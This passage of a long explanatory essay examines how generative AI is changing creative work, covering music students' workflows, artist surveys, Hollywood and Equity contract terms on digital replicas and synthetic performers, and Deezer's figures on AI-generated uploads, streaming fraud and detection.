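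People still came up with most of the ideas, though the tools influenced them. The students usually settled on a theme and a mood in a single session, before using any model, but one thought the model's early output then determined 70 or 80 per cent of the song. In the contest, the availability of models influenced the plan more. Teams divided songs into lyrics, melody and chords partly because ready-made models existed for those parts but not for verses or choruses. Similarly, Becker's photographers mostly work with whatever paper they can buy.

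The students did almost no separate preparation. None described a period set aside for study or research, and they learned what they needed by trying things. One team used a tool to describe a generated clip in words, then put those words into another tool to see what it would produce. The contest teams had extra preparation because they had to find models, convert music into the right format and often retrain a model on a particular style. Larger teams sometimes divided the models among their members and tried several at once.

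Producing variants is the task artists hand over most completely to the model, though someone still has to go through the results. One contest team generated more than 450 melodies and basslines, and another generated 10,000 lines of death-metal lyrics. One student team ran Suno about fifty times looking for a melody.

Because the tools produce so much material, selecting becomes a larger part of the work. One contest team passed its melodies through a program trained to recognise catchy ones before a musician heard them. Another found the amount of material exhilarating, though several teams found sorting it painstaking. The students had a harder time because they had skipped the preparation that would have taught them how to judge. One student team at first thought every idea was good and put in so many that the song became cluttered. Another liked the fifth version of a beat so much that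 it ignored the rest.

The students did find it easier to reject a model's ideas than a friend's. They were often too polite to criticize one another's ideas usefully, but they could ignore most of a model's output without hurting anyone. One team named its AI "Strawbae" and treated it as a member of the band, though the team had less confidence in it by the end of the course. Unlike Becker's lithograph printers, a model has no reputation to protect, so it is easy to work with but won't stop a team from releasing a poor song.

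Finishing also took a lot of work. The tools gave the students audio files in which they could not easily change single notes, and pieces from different tools did not fit together. One student spent four to five hours just editing chords. Fu and colleagues call this assembling and refining a new stage that AI has added to the creative process. The stage is new to the psychologist Teresa Amabile's model of creativity, which they started from, but hip-hop producers have long built songs out of fragments, and the contest teams had already done so with generated ones. Tools that export separate tracks and notes should reduce this work, though a beginner still has to know which notes to change.

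Fu and colleagues had no comparison group, and a ten-week deadline would hurry anyone through preparation, even without AI. Students who choose a course on AI music also probably like the tools, but that makes their difficulty with selecting and finishing more convincing.

### Does training still help?

The companies promise that the tools open art to everyone and that skill no longer matters. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that bears on both claims. They compared 50 professional visual artists, who had worked in the field for 22 years on average, with 49 non-artists. The two groups had similar levels of education and similar shares of native English speakers. Everyone used the same image model, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo.

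In four trials, participants saw a picture and tried to reproduce it with a prompt of at most 30 words, written within two minutes. In four more, they tried to produce a picture as different as possible from the one they saw, but they could not change the prompt's opening words, which named the original subject. Each prompt produced four images, and the participant picked the most suitable. The researchers measured how similar the images were to the original using CLIP, which LAION's aesthetic filter also uses. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means CLIP detects no difference.

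The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Their copies were about 0.03 closer to the original (a typical artist scored around 0.9), and their departures were about 0.02 further from it. Being an artist accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in the copying task and 1 per cent in the other. Artists made the best single images in both tasks, and as a group they produced more varied pictures when they tried to depart from the original. They were no better at picking from the four images, but these were so alike that there was little room to choose better.

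The claim about access is true in a limited sense. People with no training were nearly as good as professionals at getting a model to draw what they wanted, which few of them could have done with a brush. One of the music students doubted that they would ever have made a song without AI. But getting a picture out of a model is only a small part of entering an art world. Participants in the experiment didn't have to satisfy a client, find an audience or persuade anyone that the picture was good. Youngblood and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that lower barriers change who takes part but don't fully equalize what people make.

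Skill made a difference even on this narrow test, though only a small one. The difference might well be larger in ordinary work, because participants could not revise a prompt after seeing the result, edit an image or combine several. The experiment left out finishing, on which the music students spent so much effort. But the researchers recruited the artists through their own networks, and about a fifth waived the fee, so the artists may have tried harder. Nobody judged the quality of the images. In the second task, a picture scored well simply for being different, although the researchers checked that random words scored worse than real prompts.

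A language model can also do some of the prompting. Eisenmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Its prompts produced copies about as close to the original as the artists' did, and in the second task its pictures were on average further from the original than those of either human group. The best human results were still better, and GPT-4o's pictures were less varied than the artists'. Software can now turn a casual request into a detailed prompt, so the artists' advantage in wording prompts will probably disappear before their other advantages.

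Evidence from outside the arts gives some reason to doubt that artists can stop making things themselves, only choose among a model's outputs, and be as good as before. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which students rated design ideas from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. The students' expertise and creative ability predicted how good the revisions were, but their accuracy in judging the model's ideas did not. In a study of collaborative programming, letting an AI do the selecting instead of a person did no harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions. Programs are easier to test than songs, so this may not carry over to art.

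### Artists who knew the older models

A small number of artists worked with machine learning before anyone could use it by typing a sentence. *AI and the Arts*, an Oxford Internet Institute report by Ploin, Eynon and colleagues on research from 2019 to 2021, describes five activities that the technology added to these artists' work: doing technical research, choosing or building models, building datasets, training the models and selecting from the output.

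Jake Elwes often needed months to learn how to make a model do what they wanted. For *Zizi* (2019), Elwes took a network trained on celebrities' faces and trained it further on a few thousand pictures of drag performers. Robbie Barrat noticed that a network he was training to paint landscapes switched every few days between bright pictures and dark, moody ones. He preferred the dark ones, so he stopped the training while the network was producing them. Gathering and preparing images took these artists much of the time that the music students later saved, but they could alter the model itself.

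Some of them expected the work to get easier. Sarah Meyohas thought machine learning was too difficult at the time but would become an ordinary tool. For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) asked artists like these what happened when it became one. They identified 124 people who had made work involving machine learning before 2020, wrote to 70 and interviewed 30, including a duo they interviewed together. Nearly all of the 29 interviews took place in late 2024.

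| What the artists described | Interviews, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| A shift from glitchy, abstract images to realistic and often predictable ones | 11 |
| Prompting is restrictive | 7 |
| Newer models are harder to modify | 7 |
| Large models have become part of their practice | 12 |
| Chatbots help with technical work | 8 |
| Large models are unavoidably unethical | 4 |
| Responsibility lies with whoever uses a model | 3 |
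| Creative freedom outweighs the ethical concerns | 3 |
| Wider familiarity with AI has led the public to misread their work | 6 |
| Other artists or institutions have become sceptical or hostile | 5 |
| There was little or no community before 2020 | 10 |
| Their sense of belonging has weakened since | 5 |

The numbers show how many artists raised a point in an open conversation. Artists who did not raise it may still agree with it, so the numbers are a fair guide to the range of views but a poor guide to how common each one is.

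The aesthetic complaint is that newer models make too few mistakes. Artists had used the glitches of older networks, and several saw no value in realism for its own sake. One said that the interesting part of a model is the link between a word and an image, which is now fixed. Some also blamed the generated pictures that fill the internet for giving all AI art a reputation for slick realism. LAION's aesthetic filter favors realism, which is consistent with the complaint, but Sanchez and colleagues did not test where the look comes from. The complaint is also partly nostalgic. One artist compared the older networks to vinyl records, another admitted that their look had become a cliché, and three welcomed the change.

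Newer models are harder to modify because they are so large and often run on companies' own servers. Artists can rarely afford to train one from scratch on pictures they choose, but they can still interfere with an existing one. For *Ghosts*, Terence Broad fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to suppress its ability to generate human bodies, and found that recognisable traces of supermodels such as Kate Moss remained. Chatbots have saved artists weeks of getting code to run. One artist, who used to spend 95 per cent of the time on technical problems, now has more time for the meaning of the work. Artists have, in effect, lost some control over the models and gained time. Some dislike this exchange, partly because a technical feat is less impressive when anyone can do it with a click.

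The artists disagreed about who is ethically responsible. Some thought nobody can collect enough data without exploiting people, and one of them wondered whether a tainted model taints any work made with it. Another artist waited about six months before releasing a piece that used a large model. Others thought artists are responsible only for what they do with a tool. A third group enjoys remixing and has little respect for copyright, and one of them would happily train a model on all the music in the world.

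A third of the artists said there had hardly been a community to begin with, so it is easy to overstate how much it has weakened. Those who had met on Twitter or in small technical groups found these places larger and noisier after the image generators arrived in 2022, and two artists said that discussion on Twitter had got worse. Other people also became suspicious of the artists' work. A poet who writes programs to make poems now has to explain that this does not mean asking ChatGPT for one. An artist who works in editorial illustration has lost collaborators who object to AI on ethical grounds. Several artists in the Oxford interviews had been excited to work in a field with so few rules, and part of what they have since lost is the advantage of being early.

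The artists differ in their plans as well as their ethics. Six keep adding new tools, and six are staying with the ones they know, including one who has worked for years on a graphics card with three gigabytes of memory. Another six have stopped keeping up with new releases and want to spend the time on ideas. Two are thinking of leaving machine learning because they believe it does more harm than good. Sanchez and colleagues may have missed artists who had already left, because they found candidates through online galleries and fewer than half of those they contacted took part.

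### Artists who refuse

For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 illustrators, designers and other working artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Most refused to use generative AI. Eighty-five per cent never used it in their work, and 88 per cent never used it for images. Ninety-nine per cent disliked it, and 92 per cent disliked it strongly.

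These figures almost certainly exaggerate how common refusal is among artists in general. The first author, a professional illustrator, recruited 343 respondents through social media and online communities, and the other 35 through a convention and trusted colleagues. The researchers asked the online recruits for evidence such as a portfolio, so most respondents were probably professionals, though not necessarily typical ones. The survey was unpaid and openly about the effects of AI on the workplace, which would attract people with strong and mostly negative feelings, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Well over half of the respondents lived in the United States, and about two thirds identified as LGBTQ+.

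*Digital art work and AI* (2024), a study from China, draws on 2023 interviews with 29 visual artists and 19 curators, gallery directors and other arts professionals. It gives a very different impression from the American survey, describing AI as a common tool among younger contemporary artists in a country where the government promotes combining art and technology. The study has its own slant, since it aims to show how AI can benefit artists. The artists it covers exhibit in galleries, whereas many in the American survey take commissions, which generated pictures can more easily replace. Country, occupation and recruitment may all contribute to the contrast, and the two studies cannot separate their effects.

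Artists who use the tools do not necessarily approve of them. In *Navigating the automation of the arts*, Frątczak, Ochu, Bates and colleagues (2026) interviewed artists, curators and organisers in Britain who work with AI. Interviewees criticised automation driven by technology companies and wanted better ways for people and machines to work together.

The survey by Jiang and colleagues shows that refusing the tools takes continual effort. Some artists had tried image generators early on and stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned where the training data came from. Others avoid updating Photoshop or switch off its new features, and one had given up Adobe's software entirely. Even so, 45 per cent came across generated images in their work every day. Some clients send artists a generated picture to work from, so even those who never use an image generator can end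 up building on its output.

About a third of respondents said their clients or superiors encouraged them to use AI, about a third said they were discouraged from using it, and the rest said neither. Formally employed artists more often faced pressure to use it, usually for efficiency. One artist's boss said that employees who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI. Freelancers more often had clients who did not want it, because they worried about copyright, quality or their reputation. One illustrator found publishers strict about this and advertisers less so. Peers can also pressure artists to avoid AI. One respondent warned that art directors will blacklist an illustrator caught using it, and another had started recording how they made most of their works so they could disprove false accusations.

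Most respondents believed that AI had harmed them. Eighty per cent thought they were competing with it, 90 per cent saw fewer opportunities to earn, and 75 per cent felt less secure in their job or client base. One had lost a job, and another was planning a doctorate outside art because their current work no longer seemed sustainable. These are perceptions, and only earnings data can show how much income artists have lost. Answers to more concrete questions were milder. Fifty-four per cent said that AI had reduced their income, but 43 per cent reported no clear effect, and 65 per cent had seen no change in how quickly they had to deliver. Since nearly all the respondents dislike the technology, these answers suggest that the damage so far is uneven. But the survey may have missed some of the worst cases, because artists who have left the profession are less likely to answer a survey for professionals.

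A few respondents had gained from refusing to use the tools. One illustrator and printer found that the spread of generated pictures brought in more customers who wanted handmade things. Refusing in this way depends on having customers who care about handmade work and being free to choose among them. An employee whose manager insists on the tools is much less able to refuse. Of all respondents, 57 per cent thought that individual artists had lost bargaining power. Only 43 respondents belonged to a union or another labour organisation, so most had to negotiate alone.

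## Teams and specialist workers in film and music

Illustrators often work alone, but people who make films and recordings usually work in teams, and many have a union to bargain for them. A tool that takes over one specialist's task also affects the rest of the team, because people on a production learn from each other and find later jobs through each other. Some of the best evidence on how much these ties matter comes from the theatre.

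### Ties between Broadway's creators

Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, studied 474 new musicals produced for Broadway from 1945 to 1989 and the 2,092 people who created them. The core team is usually six freelancers: a composer, a lyricist, a librettist who writes the plot and dialogue, a choreographer, a director and a producer. The data exclude performers but include 49 shows that never opened, because their creators had worked together as closely as the creators of hit shows.

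Rodgers and Hammerstein's *Carousel* (1945) shows what such ties can do. By convention, the big love song came about halfway through a musical, once the two leads had met. Rodgers and Hammerstein wanted one earlier, so they wrote about a love the characters only imagine. Rodgers had a gift for cynical songs about love and Hammerstein for wide-eyed ones, and the idea needed both. It was also risky, and Uzzi and Spiro think the risk was easier to take because the two men had already made *Oklahoma!* together.

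To look for this pattern across the whole industry, Uzzi and Spiro linked everyone who had worked on the same show, and dropped people who had gone seven years without a new one. In an average year the network had about 500 active artists with 29 ties each. They then asked how far it was a small world, meaning a network where most people's collaborators have also worked with each other, yet only a few steps separate any two people. The small-world quotient, Q, measures this:

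Q = (clustering ÷ random clustering) ÷ (path length ÷ random path length)

Clustering measures how often two people who have each worked with the same third person have also worked with each other. Path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two people. The random values come from an imaginary network with the same team sizes and the same number of shows per person, but with people assigned to shows by chance. The comparison is necessary because all members of a team count as tied to each other, so even random teams produce a lot of clustering.

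Suppose a network has a clustering of 0.6 and a path length of 2.4, while the random network has 0.2 and 2.0. The network is three times as clustered as the random one, but its paths are only 1.2 times as long, so Q is 3 ÷ 1.2, or 2.5.

Uzzi and Spiro found that musicals did better financially and with critics as Q rose, but only up to a point, after which they did worse. When Q is low, few people link one team to another, and those who do are often strangers to their new colleagues, who have little reason to trust an unfamiliar idea from them. When Q is very high, the same people keep working together. They mostly tell each other what they all already know, and they give friends places that newcomers might have filled better.

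Q describes the whole of Broadway in a given year, so a producer cannot use it to judge one team. The study is also observational, and it covers 45 years in which Broadway changed in many other ways and television and Hollywood competed for its talent. Uzzi and Spiro controlled for talent, economic conditions and the ties within each team, but these controls cannot rule out other explanations.

In 2001, the American sociologist Ronald Burt asked managers at a large electronics company how they would improve its supply chain. Senior managers gave higher ratings to ideas from those who brokered between groups (*Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, 2004). De Vaan, Vedres and Stark (2015) found, in Burgdorf and colleagues' summary, that teams of video-game developers were more creative when their members also belonged to other groups with different styles and the team tolerated and used the differences.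 A broker may only know people in two groups, whereas these developers had worked in both. Film freelancers are often in the same position as the developers, as when a sound editor goes from a horror film to a documentary.

### If a tool replaces a specialist

These studies predate generative tools, so applying their findings to those tools is an inference. A team of seven has 21 possible working ties between pairs of members. Without one specialist there are 15, and without two there are 10. The loss between teams can be larger. If two teams of seven share one member, that person connects each of the six others on one team to each of the six on the other, for a total of 36 pairs. If a tool replaces the shared member, all 36 pairs lose that connection.

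Assistants' training could also suffer. Uzzi and Spiro point out that collaborators see how a piece of work is made, while everyone else has to guess from the result. An assistant who cleans up footage for an editor also gets to watch the editor make decisions. If a tool takes over the cleaning up, the editor loses little, but assistants may lose a large part of their training to become editors.

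These changes would not necessarily make the work worse, since an industry whose members know each other too well might benefit from losing some ties. According to Kellogg Insight's *Teamwork Takes Center Stage*, Broadway teams had settled at about seven people by 1930 because that size let people specialise without making the group too hard to coordinate. If a tool covers some of the specialities, the best size may be smaller. The people left over could form more teams, and a technician who runs the tools for many productions could become a broker between their teams.

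No study seems to have compared collaboration networks in film or music before and after generative AI arrived. The nearest evidence comes from a consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Individuals with an AI tool did about as well as two-person teams without one. Technical and commercial staff normally proposed different kinds of solution, but with the tool both groups proposed more balanced ones. So a model can supply some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. The experiment was too short to show what people fail to learn without that colleague.

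### A film production, stage by stage

Producers have described using generative tools at most stages of film-making, though they give few figures. Script development is the least documented stage, since screenwriters who consult a chatbot have little reason to say so.

**Preparation.** Netflix told shareholders in October 2025 that the makers of its Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* had used generative tools to explore ideas for costumes and sets. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, had said in July that film-makers were also using AI for previsualisation, which means making a rough moving version of a scene before shooting it. Storyboard and concept artists usually do this work. Netflix didn't say in either statement how many of these artists the productions hired, so the tools may have replaced some of them or only given them more to choose from.

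**Shooting.** A synthetic performer is a generated figure that looks like a real person but is not a copy of any particular person. The best known is Tilly Norwood, whom the producer Eline Van der Velden presented as an actress in September 2025. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors, objected that the character came from a program trained on the work of real performers. In 2026, however, two people at the studios told TheWrap that using synthetic performers was still hypothetical for them (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

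The clearest claims about post-production concern visual effects. The makers of *El Eternauta*, an Argentine series on Netflix, used generative tools to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Sarandos said that they finished the sequence ten times faster than usual methods would have allowed, and that the series could not have afforded it otherwise. If so, the tools took no work from effects artists on that sequence, since nobody would have paid them to make it. But the next production may well expect the same speed on a shot it would otherwise have paid artists to make.

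Sarandos also said that the whole of *Pedro Páramo* (2024), which used AI to make actors look younger, cost about as much as the effects alone on *The Irishman* (2019). The comparison is weak evidence about generative AI in particular, because the films needed different amounts of work and effects improved in other ways during the five years between them. Jon Erwin, who created Amazon's biblical series *House of David*, has said that its second season used AI in more than 350 shots, which suggests that the technique is no longer just an occasional experiment.

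Sometimes a tool adds to the work of specialists without replacing it. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones worked with a dialect coach on their Hungarian lines in *The Brutalist* (2024), but some sounds remained wrong even after re-recording. The film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native speaker, then took on the extra job of recording those sounds himself, and software from Respeecher blended them into the actors' voices.

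The Swedish film *Watch the Skies* reached American cinemas in May 2025 with its original cast speaking English. The actors re-recorded their own lines, and software altered their mouths to match. This kept the actors' own voices in their performances, but it left no work for the English-speaking actors who would normally dub such a film. In March 2025 Amazon went further and began testing machine-made voices on films and series that had no dub. It later withdrew an English version of the anime series *Banana Fish* when viewers and voice actors complained after its release.

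The animated feature *Critterz*, which OpenAI supported with tools and computing power, was meant to use AI throughout. When its producers announced the plan in September 2025, they hoped to make the film in about nine months instead of the usual three years, for less than 30 million dollars. They still planned to hire human actors for the voices and artists to draw sketches that would be fed into the models.

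These figures come from companies that sell the films or the tools. The companies tend to report speed and cost but not crew size, so it is impossible to work out how many people a tool replaced.

### Session musicians and producers

Musicians have long hired other musicians by the session, for records and for the demos songwriters use to sell songs. Some songwriters in Nashville now save money by generating their demos with Suno, because a demo only has to let a singer or label imagine the finished record. But demo sessions have also been a way into the business, and a generated demo doesn't give musicians that chance to meet. Trisha Yearwood met Garth Brooks when they were both singing on a demo in the late 1980s, and she later sang on his albums and opened his concerts.

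The producer's job changes in a different way, as the students who spent hours repairing generated tracks discovered. A producer may also use a model together with other musicians. The country singer Randy Travis released "Where That Came From" in 2024, after a stroke had severely limited his speech. James Dupré sang the song first, and a model trained on Travis's old recordings then changed Dupré's voice into Travis's. Travis's longtime producer, Kyle Lehning, oversaw the work.

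Recording contracts protect some of these people better than others. Under an agreement with SAG-AFTRA, which also represents singers, a record company needs an artist's consent to release a recording that contains a digital replica of the artist's voice. The company must get this consent in a separate document with a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The clause helps singers whose voices a company might want to copy, but it doesn't help a backing singer or a guitarist when a producer generates a part that imitates nobody in particular.

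### Contracts that divide the work

In Hollywood, contracts set out part of the division of labour that Becker described. These contracts, which studios and streaming services negotiate through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), determine what a producer may do without a writer or an actor.

The current contract of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Writers approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). It keeps the protections that writers won after their 2023 strike. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, these include promises to tell writers when material they receive involved AI and not to force them to use the tools. Under a new provision described in the WGA's summary, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative system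 must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The guild had wanted more, but the studios did not agree to pay writers for this use, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

Another clause in the WGA's summary, unrelated to AI, may matter more for how writers learn. Some series must employ two writers during production besides the showrunner, who runs the series. From 2027 this rule will also cover pay-television and big-budget streaming series whose writers' rooms overlap with production for up to three weeks. It guarantees that at least two more writers can watch their scripts being filmed, the kind of first-hand learning that Uzzi and Spiro describe.

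The actors' contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, is much more detailed. Many of its clauses concern digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. The table gives the main rules from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| What a producer wants to do | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
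| Scan an actor to make a replica | The actor's consent, and a business reason that the producer can state |
| Make a replica from the film's own footage, without a scan | The same protections as for a scanned replica |
| Use a replica that the production did not make | Consent, at least the minimum daily rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) wherever a live performance would earn them |
| Use a replica to dub an actor into another language | Consent, for films and series that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
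| Alter a performance with a replica | No further consent if the change stays within what was performed, recorded or in the script the actor had by the last day of the scene |
| Use a replica during a strike | Forbidden if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Transfer a replica to another company | The producer stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner, which must accept the same rules |

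The previous rule let producers use an actor's replica for dubbing without asking. The new rule reverses this, giving actors a say over versions made without them. It would not have prevented the English version of *Watch the Skies*, whose actors took part.

Consent protects an actor less when they badly need the job. In its answers to members' questions about the 2023 contract, SAG-AFTRA confirmed that a producer could refuse to hire an actor who would not agree to a digital replica. A star can probably insist on different terms, but an actor with two lines usually cannot. The new contract requires the producer to have a reason for a scan, though the producer doesn't have to volunteer it.

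Pay rules can discourage advertisers from replacing an actor with a digital replica, even when the actor agrees and the replica saves a day's filming. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that under the 2025 contract for commercials, an advertiser that uses a replica in place of the actor owes one and a half times the minimum session fee for each commercial. The advertiser must also pay for the commercial's use as if the actor had appeared in person, although it can count one session fee towards that payment.

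### Synthetic performers in the actors' contract

Synthetic performers are harder to deal with because there is no actor to ask or pay. TheWrap reports that SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a fee nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". A production using a synthetic performer would have paid the amount a union member would have earned in the role into a fund, so it could not save money by avoiding actors.

The studios would not accept this. According to TheWrap's sources, they argued that they were not yet using synthetic performers, and that they dislike writing rules for a technology before anyone has established how to use it. That is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, which could soon be out of date, but it is less convincing against a simple fee, which would cost the studios nothing as long as they kept hiring actors.

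The two sides agreed on a weaker test. The producers endorse a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". It must also be better than what a replica of a real actor could provide. The producer must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned.

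The contract does not define "significant additional value", and critics within the union think the phrase is too vague to enforce, RedShark News reports. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetic performers by citing scenes too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. The union could reply that a replica of an actor, who would have to consent and be paid, could be used instead. Crabtree-Ireland also expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the schedule.

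The critics are right about the wording, but the risk of open-ended damages may still deter a cautious studio. A month's delay would deter the producers of a television series in the middle of shooting more than those of a feature planned a year ahead. How well the rules deter studios will depend largely on the first few arbitrations. Under the definition, a figure counts as synthetic only if no human provides its voice. A studio could therefore avoid these rules by generating a character's face and body and hiring an actor to speak the lines, though it would have to pay that actor.

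The actors' terms on training are much the same as the writers'. If a producer sells performances to an unaffiliated company to train a publicly available commercial model, it must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence. Under this wording, a studio that trains a private model on its own films has no duty to tell the union.

Of the members who voted, 91.42 per cent approved the contract, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). But only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), so the result is weak evidence of what most members think. The studios had asked for four years instead of the usual three to give the industry more stability. As a result, actors cannot strike over synthetic performers until 2030, as *SAG-AFTRA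 Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* notes. That is a long wait if the tools keep improving at their recent pace.

Actors also approved new contracts for television animation in October 2026, with 94.5 per cent in favour. Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, reports stronger AI protections and a 12.6 per cent pay rise over the term. Earlier terms, described in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025), already required regular meetings with producers to discuss AI, including ways to track the use of replicas. These meetings let the two sides adjust to new tools before a contract expires, which matters more when contracts last four years.

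Effects artists have much less of this protection. Most have no union contract, although many of the documented uses of AI in film affect their work.

### Equity's agreement in Britain

The British actors' union, Equity, treated the American contract as a minimum. It said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard" on AI, according to Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries*. It had some leverage, because 99.6 per cent of voters in a non-binding ballot in December 2025 said they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set. Turnout was 75.1 per cent.

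In November 2026 Equity announced an agreement with Pact, which represents British film and television producers. Almost 8,000 members had until the end of the month to vote on it, and the union recommended that they accept it. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) quotes the union's general secretary, Paul W. Fleming, calling the AI terms "the best" in the business. According to a Guardian report summarised in EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), producers would have to pay performers for the use of their replicas and get their permission for each project. Producers would also have to restrict access to the replicas, and could not use them during a strike if the performer's consent was required.

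These terms resemble the American ones, so Fleming's claim is hard to assess without comparing the full contracts. Equity had wanted producers to obtain informed consent before using performances to train AI, but it did not get explicit protection against this use. Britain has no general right to one's own image, according to a government report cited by EconoTimes. A performer who works outside an agreement like this one therefore has much less to rely on.

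## Labels, streaming services and galleries as filters

The unions' contracts protect performers whom a producer wants to hire, but most people who make songs or pictures first have to get past someone who decides what to release, play or hang. The American sociologist Paul Hirsch gave the standard account of how this selection works in *Processing Fads and Fashions* (1972). He studied publishers, record companies and film companies through the trade press and 53 interviews.

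These firms don't know where the next good work will come from or what the public will buy. They employ talent scouts to find artists and press agents to deal with the media. They also release far more items than they expect to sell well, spend most of the promotion money on a few, and let the rest fail. This made sense for records because making one cost little compared with what a hit could earn.

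The firms still depended on gatekeepers they did not own, such as radio stations. A record company could try to win over a station with advertising and attention, but a station that gave in too often would damage its own reputation. Hirsch described this arrangement as a system of filters, in which each organisation passes on only some of what it receives and the audience chooses from what is left. He later stressed in *Cultural Industries Revisited* that distributors and gatekeepers connect artists with the public.

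### When a track costs almost nothing

Suppose that a song costs €5,000 to record and release, and that one song in a hundred succeeds. The successful song has to earn €500,000 to cover the cost of all hundred. If each song costs €1, the successful one has to earn only €100. These invented figures show why cheap generation encourages people to release songs that no record company would have paid for.

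Nobody has to approve these songs, either. Digital distributors such as DistroKid and CD Baby deliver tracks to streaming services for a fee. Many charge a flat yearly price for unlimited uploads, so they have little financial reason to turn anything away.

A label can now wait to see which songs attract listeners before it spends anything. In 2025 Hallwood Media signed Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses Suno to turn her lyrics into songs by a singer called Xania Monet. The songs already had millions of streams. The label was scouting for talent, as in Hirsch's model, but it had not paid for the thousands of generated acts that nobody played. TechRadar's *Spotify is cracking down on AI voice clones* also mentions AI musicians "scoring big record deals".

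Some people upload large numbers of generated tracks and collect royalties by having software play each one a little, so that no single track attracts attention. They want to avoid a hit, whereas Hirsch assumed that firms overproduce because they want one. They also need neither a gatekeeper's approval nor an audience. One American pleaded guilty to running an $8 million scheme of this kind, according to The Next Web (2026).

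### What Deezer has counted

The most detailed figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run an AI detector on new music since January 2025. The early figures in the table are from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*, PUSH.fm's *Deezer reports 60,000 AI-generated tracks uploaded daily* and Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. The last row is from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The final column is calculated from the other two. In April 2025, for example, 20,000 AI tracks were 18 per cent of about 111,000 uploads, which leaves about 91,000 other tracks.

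| Date | Fully generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

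Generated uploads grew ninefold in a year and a half, while other uploads hardly changed. So far, generated tracks have mostly added to the usual supply rather than replacing it. The last column also includes partly generated songs and any generated ones the detector missed, so it may hide some decline in music made entirely by people.

The share passed one half only on the busiest days. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, October 2026) repeats the June figures, so growth may have slowed, or Deezer may not have updated them. The article also gives a total of more than 42 million generated tracks detected by August. The daily figures add up to only about 29 million, and Deezer may have found the rest among older uploads.

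Other services also seem to receive similarly large numbers of AI-generated songs. Apple Music's executives say more than a third of its uploads are fully AI-generated, according to The Next Web. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a report that puts the share at 56.9 per cent of new independent songs in China.

People play very little of this music. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* put its share of Deezer's streams at about 0.5 per cent in November 2025, and Deezer has since given a range of 1 to 3 per cent. The company attributes the low share to its policy of leaving generated tracks out of playlists and recommendations. These figures therefore don't measure how much people would listen if Deezer recommended the tracks like any others.

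Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent of streams across its whole catalogue. If generated tracks had 3 per cent of all streams and 85 per cent of those were fraudulent, they would account for about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points. Most fraudulent streams on Deezer are therefore probably of other music. A ban on generated tracks would remove a cheap source of material for fraud but leave most of the fraud in place.

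### How the detector works

All these figures depend on Deezer's own detector. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is large and that the detector is accurate.

A music model typically generates a compressed code and then expands it into a sound wave. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that the layers that expand the code leave small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. These frequencies depend on the network's design, regardless of the music it was trained on. Listeners usually can't hear the peaks, but a detector can look for them by averaging a track's spectrum over time, subtracting the smooth part and checking whether the remaining peaks match a known pattern.

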